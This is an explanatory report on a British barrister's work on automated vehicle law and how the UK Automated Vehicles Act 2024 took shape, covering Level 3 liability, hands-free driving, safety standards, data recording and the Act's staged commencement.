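That argument relies on the authors' weak premise that Level 3 cars, by definition, need constant monitoring. On the SAE scale that is true of Level 2, but at Level 3 the person only has to take over on request. The podcast episode *Computer says "Go!"*, about an imaginary Level 3 accident in 2023, also describes the driver as taking over on request, although it recommends the 2019 book as further reading. The authors did say that it was unknown whether people would have to intervene without a request, and they listed constant concentration among their assumptions, but several of their conclusions depend on that assumption.

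| Conclusion in the 2019 chapter | If the person must watch throughout | If the person must only respond to requests |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 Act is highly unlikely to cover Level 3 cars | Follows, because the Act excludes driving that somebody needs to monitor | Does not follow; the minister could list a car that drives safely enough |
| Hesitating over the red car may be negligent | Follows | Hard to sustain, because the car made no request |
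| Losing focus on the road is negligent | Follows | Does not follow if the person could still take over in time |
| The Law Commissions' proposal does not suit Level 3 | Follows | Much weaker |
| Responding badly to a request may be negligent | Follows | Follows |
| Proving who caused a crash will be complex and expensive | Follows | Follows |

The first row matters most to an injured person, because it decides whether they can claim directly from the insurer without proving fault. Engineers usually place automated lane-keeping systems at Level 3. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that such a system performs the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads, so a minister could consider listing a car that has one. The level does not settle whether a car can be listed, since the 2018 Act never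 mentions the scale, and the Department for Transport no longer refers to levels, according to the Greater London Authority.

The lane-change example is still useful because it closely matches the position of someone supervising a Level 2 car. That person is legally the driver and has to intervene when a reasonable driver would, however sophisticated the car seems. British drivers can already buy Level 2 cars that let them take their hands off the wheel.

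### Hands-free driving

In April 2023 the government approved Ford's BlueCruise system for certain motorways. It was available at first only on the 2023 Mustang Mach-E, and Ford described it as Level 2, according to the RAC Foundation's *Self-driving Ford cleared for motorways* (2023). The system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle in front. Many reports called the Mach-E Britain's first "self-driving" car, but a specialist at the insurers' research centre, Thatcham Research, corrected them in its *Ford pioneers ‘hands-off, eyes-on’ driving in the UK*.

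Glassbrook explained in MotorPro's *Big interview* that the Ford was not an automated vehicle under the 2018 Act, because the minister had not listed it and its driver had to monitor it. Even so, he called letting drivers take their hands off the wheel "a profound step in both regulatory and practical terms". He said the legal standard for driving had hardly changed since *Nettleship v Weston*, and a court might one day have to decide how attentive a hands-free driver should be.

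He thought official guidance had not kept up. Rule 150 of the Highway Code told drivers in general terms not to let assistance systems distract them, and rule 160 told them to keep both hands on the wheel. He wanted clearer information for drivers, and for the police and National Highways officers who deal with collisions, but he did not propose new wording for the Code. International bodies had negotiated the rules for driver assistance "quietly", as technical standards, and he thought hands-free driving was too big a change to introduce that way.

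These systems have since spread. Autocar reported that Ford would extend BlueCruise to the Puma, Puma Gen-E, Kuga and Ranger from spring 2026, for £17.99 a month. The driver remains responsible, so a victim still has to prove negligence. Drivers who cause a crash by not paying attention cannot claim for their own injuries from compulsory insurance. The Highway Code's added section on self-driving vehicles does not help the driver of a hands-free Ford, because that car is not self-driving.

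The government has done more to prevent misleading descriptions. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous driving" to market a vehicle to the British public unless the government has listed or authorised it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). This should reduce the confusion that followed the Ford announcement. But Glassbrook mainly asked for drivers to be taught when to take back the wheel, and the marketing rules don't provide for that.

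### The 2024 textbook

Glassbrook's article "An A to Z of Automated and Electric Vehicle Law", published in the *Journal of Personal Injury Law* in 2021, covered the legal routes that both kinds of vehicle had taken so far (Temple Garden Chambers, 2021). His book *Advanced, Automated and Electric Vehicle Law*, published in February 2024, widened his subject much further. "Advanced" refers to driver assistance, so the book covers cars like the hands-free Ford as well as those that drive themselves.

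The 2019 book had 13 chapters, five of them on the 2018 Act. The 2024 book has 31 chapters in 648 pages. Twelve cover civil law, and most of these deal with a particular kind of claim, such as those over vehicle defects, deliveries, electric charging or smaller electric vehicles. Five chapters cover criminal offences, and six cover public law, from equality to the environment. Others cover vehicle specifications and testing prototypes, which a lawyer advising a manufacturer would need long before any crash. The 2019 chapter was closer to an essay on problems that had not yet arisen, whereas the 2024 book's arrangement suits a practitioner whose client has a specific problem.

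The published praise for both books is warm but not very informative. A review in *The Barrister*, quoted by the publisher of Glassbrook and colleagues, called the 2019 book "a pathfinder" and recommended it to all drivers considering the new technology. Mr Justice Sweeting, a High Court judge, wrote that he could think of no better guide to the field than Glassbrook, but this was in his foreword to the 2024 book, not in an independent assessment.

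The book came out about three months before the Automated Vehicles Bill became law, so readers have to check its account of the Bill against the final Act.

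## What did Glassbrook tell lawmakers, and what did the law become?

Glassbrook's best-documented advice to lawmakers is a response he wrote with two other barristers in March 2021 for the Bar Council, which represents about 17,000 barristers in England and Wales. The response supported most of the Law Commissions' proposals for regulating automated vehicles, and much of what it supported is now in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. But most of the Act's central rules were still not in force in June 2026, and London's first robotaxis still had human drivers in September 2026.

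### A review in three rounds

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commissions to review the law on automated vehicles. The Commissions published a consultation paper on safety and liability that November and another on passenger services in October 2019. A third paper, in December 2020, proposed a complete regulatory framework and asked 58 questions. The final report followed in 2022. According to HFW's *UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the Act is largely based on that report.

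The first paper thanked Glassbrook, among other lawyers and academics, for an unspecified contribution, as Temple Garden Chambers' *Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2018) records. The Bar Council answered the first two papers in February 2019 and February 2020. Glassbrook led the team that answered the third, according to his chambers' notice *Automated vehicles* (2021). He wrote with Adam King and Lucy McCormick, barristers from two other sets of chambers, on behalf of the Bar Council's Law Reform Committee, so their answers give the Bar Council's position and not necessarily Glassbrook's own.

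The Bar Council's response was one of 117. The Law Commission's *Responses to Automated Vehicles consultation paper 3* also lists carmakers, insurers, cycling groups and Scarlett Milligan, Glassbrook's co-author in 2019, who responded separately. The Bar Council mostly agreed with proposals the Law Commissions had already drafted. Where the Act matches its answers, both may have followed the Law Commissions, so the match does not show that the response influenced the law.

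### When is a car driving itself?

The Bar Council agreed with the Law Commissions' proposal that a car should not count as self-driving if the user-in-charge has to monitor the car, its surroundings or the way it drives. It also agreed that a self-driving car could issue a transition demand, provided the demand was clear and timely. The car would have to shut off any screen the person was using for something other than driving, give signals by sight, sound and touch, and allow the person enough time to understand the situation on the road.

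In their 2019 book, Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan thought the user-in-charge idea unsuitable for Level 3. The 2020 proposal may have removed their objection, because a car that needed watching would fail the test. However, a committee response cannot show whether Glassbrook had changed his mind.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which campaigns for injured people, took a very different view in its response, *Automated vehicles* (2021). It doubted that having a human in charge makes driving safer, since human error causes so many collisions. It wanted any car capable of driving itself to count as self-driving, even if somebody had to monitor it. It also wanted the law to presume after a crash that the car had been driving itself, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

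APIL's main concern was that people injured by partly automated cars would have to bring expensive product liability claims instead of claiming compensation from the insurer under the 2018 Act. That concern is justified where the technology failed and the person in the driving seat did nothing wrong, but overstated where that person was careless, because the victim can still sue them for negligence.

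Section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is much closer to the Bar Council's answer. A vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The last phrase could matter for vehicles with nobody on board, because a remote worker who advises a vehicle when it meets an unexpected obstacle is not necessarily watching in order to intervene at once.

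The Bar Council had been more hesitant about such vehicles. They ranged from small delivery robots to full-sized passenger vehicles, and it suggested regulating each category separately. The Act instead applies one self-driving test to all of them, but allows the minister to license the operators of vehicles that travel without a user-in-charge. An operator would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey.

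### How long should a person have to take over?

International rules for automated lane-keeping systems require at least ten seconds' notice before the driver must take over. In *Safety standards for autonomous vehicles should be high to ensure success*, the law firm Kennedys said it was "deeply concerned" about using a set period in an emergency. A driver on a motorway might need to react sooner, but ten seconds might also be too short to understand what was happening. Kennedys argued that a car should handle emergencies itself, at least as well as a person would.

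The Law Commissions summarised the consultation in *Automated vehicles* in July 2021. They cited a research review for the Department for Transport, which found literature suggesting that ten seconds was enough time to take over, but no single accepted figure. The time needed depended on traffic, the design of the warning, and the person's age and experience.

Where a vehicle must be able to issue transition demands, section 7 of the Act requires the minister to impose requirements designed to make the transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it does not set a number of seconds. The vehicle must keep driving safely during that period and deal safely with the situation if nobody takes over. These rules meet much of Kennedys' objection, although they do not forbid a transition demand in an emergency.

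The Act also requires the minister to consider whether disabled people can perceive the demand. The Bar Council had supported signals that people with hearing loss could use, and pointed out that these would also help anyone wearing headphones or unaware of their own hearing loss.

The Law Commissions proposed that the person should regain a driver's legal obligations when the transition period ended, whether or not they had taken control. The Bar Council broadly accepted this, but noted that a person might have good reason to realise sooner that the car needed help. It thought the courts might have to decide whether someone who ignored such a warning sign could be liable before the period ended.

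### How safe is safe enough?

The Law Commissions asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver.

The Bar Council chose the competent and careful driver as its standard. Courts had applied essentially the same standard to people for much of the last century, while vehicles and traffic changed. It was also familiar, and the Bar Council thought the public was less likely to understand or trust laws based on many technical criteria. It accepted that full automation might eventually require a different approach.

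APIL preferred a car that was safer overall than the average driver, and argued that a higher standard would hold back technology that could prevent injuries. Kennedys wanted cars to be at least as safe as a reasonably competent and careful driver, and on many occasions safer, with better reaction times. New Law Journal's *Regulating driverless vehicles* (2021) contrasted Kennedys with the Bar Council, but the two were fairly close, since both started from the standard of a careful driver. The main disagreement was with APIL, because drunk, tired and distracted drivers bring down the average, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

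None of the three options won a clear majority. In August 2022 the UK government proposed the competent and careful driver as its safety ambition, and described this as safer than the average human driver.

The Act requires the minister to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to achieve safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without authorised automated vehicles. LexisNexis' article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lists this provision among the most significant amendments made during the Bill's passage. Existing criminal law already judged careless driving against a "competent and careful driver", so Parliament could have taken the phrase from there without the Bar Council suggesting it.

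The statutory standard is also less precise than it sounds. It governs how the minister writes the principles, while an individual vehicle has to be "acceptably safe", which the minister decides with particular regard to those principles. The Bar Council had agreed that the minister should make the decision with advice from a specialist regulator. APIL wanted the minister to use objective safety criteria, with a legal duty to promote safety.

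### Records, explanations and regulators

The Bar Council supported "black box" recorders, which would help inquests, criminal trials and civil claims establish what happened. It agreed that a self-driving car should record when and where its system switched on and off, and that whoever controlled the data should have to give insurers what they needed to decide claims fairly. APIL wanted injured people and their lawyers to have the same access.

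The Law Commissions proposed keeping the records for three years, the usual time limit for starting an injury claim. The Bar Council understood the reason but doubted that this was practical, because other countries used six months and nobody had established how much data there would be or what it would cost to store. It also raised concerns about cybersecurity and the environmental effects of so much storage.

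APIL thought three years was too short, because children and people who lack mental capacity have longer to claim. It suggested that a car could upload only the data from a collision and the moments just before it, which would be kept until any legal proceedings ended. This is the better answer to the storage problem, but it depends on the car detecting the collision. The Law Commissions warned that a recorder might miss a "soft" collision, such as one with a motorcyclist.

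Section 14 of the Act allows regulations to require companies to collect information and share it with public authorities and private businesses, including insurers. The regulations must specify the purpose of the sharing. The section sets no retention period and does not specifically mention claimants, so it leaves the details of both arguments to later rules.

In 2017 Glassbrook wanted software's reasoning put into terms that people could examine in court. The Bar Council later recommended that vehicles using artificial intelligence should be able to explain their decisions where this did not reduce safety. It recognised that forcing software to reason in ways that people can follow might make it drive less well. It also preferred official guidance to legislation because guidance is easier to update. The Act allows the government to demand information from the company about "whether, how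 or why" a vehicle broke a traffic rule.

The Bar Council warned that a regulator with legal powers would still be "toothless" without the money and staff to investigate and test vehicles. Because there were so few specialists, it wanted one body to approve vehicles and monitor them in use. The Act allows the government to charge companies fees for authorisations and operator licences, but that does not guarantee an adequate budget. The government has decided not to use its powers to charge fees for passenger service permits yet, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

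### Criminal responsibility

The Bar Council agreed that a user-in-charge should not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The user would remain responsible for matters such as insurance, reporting accidents and making sure that children wear seat belts.

It is harder to judge a driver who takes over from a car already in trouble. The Law Commissions proposed a defence for a person who takes control and then commits a driving offence, if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided" it. The Bar Council thought this too strict, because competent drivers vary and one might have avoided a crash that another, also responding reasonably, did not. It suggested applying the ordinary standard of careful driving and taking into account that the car had created the difficulty. It added that, in the early years, the decision to take over should never itself be a crime. APIL accepted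 the proposed defence, but many other respondents shared the Bar Council's concern, and the Law Commissions said they would consider adding an element of reasonableness.

Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires anyone who relies on the user-in-charge's protection from prosecution to prove certain facts. The car's record of when its system was on could therefore matter in a criminal trial as well as an insurance claim.

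The Bar Council also supported criminal offences for companies that mislead the safety regulator, and for the senior managers responsible. It objected to the proposed test for the most serious version of the offence, where somebody dies or is seriously injured. Suppose a company hides the fact that its cameras work badly in low sun, and one of its cars later hits a cyclist at sunset. Under the proposal, the company could be guilty of the most serious version if hiding the fault had increased the risk of that type of crash, even if it probably did not cause this one.

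The Bar Council thought that too wide, but suggested an alternative that was also severe. A company that increased the risk would face the higher penalty unless it proved that its wrongdoing had caused no harm. This would make the punishment depend on causation, as the Bar Council wanted, but shift the burden of proof to the defendant. The Bar Council justified the shift on the ground that it is difficult to trace a death back to a false statement made to a regulator.

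The Law Commissions had suggested that regulators could recommend meetings between companies and victims' families. The Bar Council, also wary of leniency, warned that the public would not accept such a meeting as a substitute for prosecuting managers who had cut corners to save money and shared responsibility for a death.

The Act makes it an offence to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with an aggravated version for cases involving death or serious injury. It also allows the government to make a company nominate an individual responsible for the information it provides. Some respondents had asked for a single accountable manager, but the Bar Council had agreed that senior managers should be liable.

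### Compensation and training

The Bar Council thought the 2018 Act's rules on causation and contributory negligence were adequate for the time being, but found some of the wording difficult. It supported compensation for people injured by uninsured automated vehicles, which the Act did not cover.

It was more critical of product liability law, which an insurer might use to try to recover its money from a manufacturer. Software installed in a new car was probably a "product", but a later update sent over the internet might not be. The law also barred claims more than ten years after a product was supplied, but the average car scrapped in 2015 was nearly 14 years old. The Bar Council agreed with the Law Commissions that the government should review the law for all products together. APIL replied that such a wide review was unlikely, and wanted to extend insurers' liability to every vehicle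 capable of driving itself. The 2024 Act still makes the insurer's liability depend on whether the car was actually driving itself.

The Bar Council and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) both wanted drivers to understand the technology better. The Bar Council observed that the driving test and the Highway Code dated from the 1930s and assumed that a person was in full control. People supported training for automated features but disagreed about who should provide it. APIL thought a central course would go out of date too quickly as software changed, and preferred manuals, videos and notices with each update.

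### From the Act to the road

The Act became law on 20 May 2024. The next day Glassbrook and Emma Northey published an article on AEVlaw.com about how it came about and what would follow, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). In April 2025 he wrote there about the government's guidance on when the Act would take effect, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Coming into force* (2025). His other articles covered the government's plans in 2022, and robots and passenger trials in January 2026.

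Ministers have brought the Act into force in stages. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) explain in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that only its general provisions took effect immediately. Digital Policy Alert describes later stages in *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

| Part of the Act | Position by mid-June 2026 |
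|---|---|
| General provisions (Part 7) | In force since 20 May 2024 |
| Rules extending "vehicle parts" to software (sections 55 and 56) | In force |
| Permits for automated passenger services (most of Part 5) | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Authorising vehicles and licensing their operators (Part 1) | Not in force |

The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first one. The UK government published a draft, *Automated vehicles*, for consultation on 17 June 2026. The draft leaves it to other regulations to cover the safety of handing control back to a person. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* had set the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation.

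Passenger services had a quicker route. CiTTi Magazine's *UK to fast track rollout of driverless passenger services under AV Act* reported that ministers wanted to allow services without a driver or safety operator from spring 2026. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament on 23 April, in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, that the government was laying the necessary regulations, which took effect on 15 May. Permits can last up to five years, and any safety driver used during the pilot period must hold a taxi or private hire licence.

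Uber and Wayve's robotaxis in London did not use this route. Ingham (2026) reported in August, in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, that Transport for London had licensed them for supervised trips. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called theirs the city's first self-driving taxi service, but pictured an Uber driver with hands ready to intervene. Under section 1 of the Act, a car is not travelling autonomously while somebody is monitoring it in that way.

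Popa found that the driverless permit route was still unused on 4 September 2026. Six days later, in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blamed the delay on technical problems, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle at City Hall. A driverless passenger pilot in London was therefore unlikely to begin before 2027.
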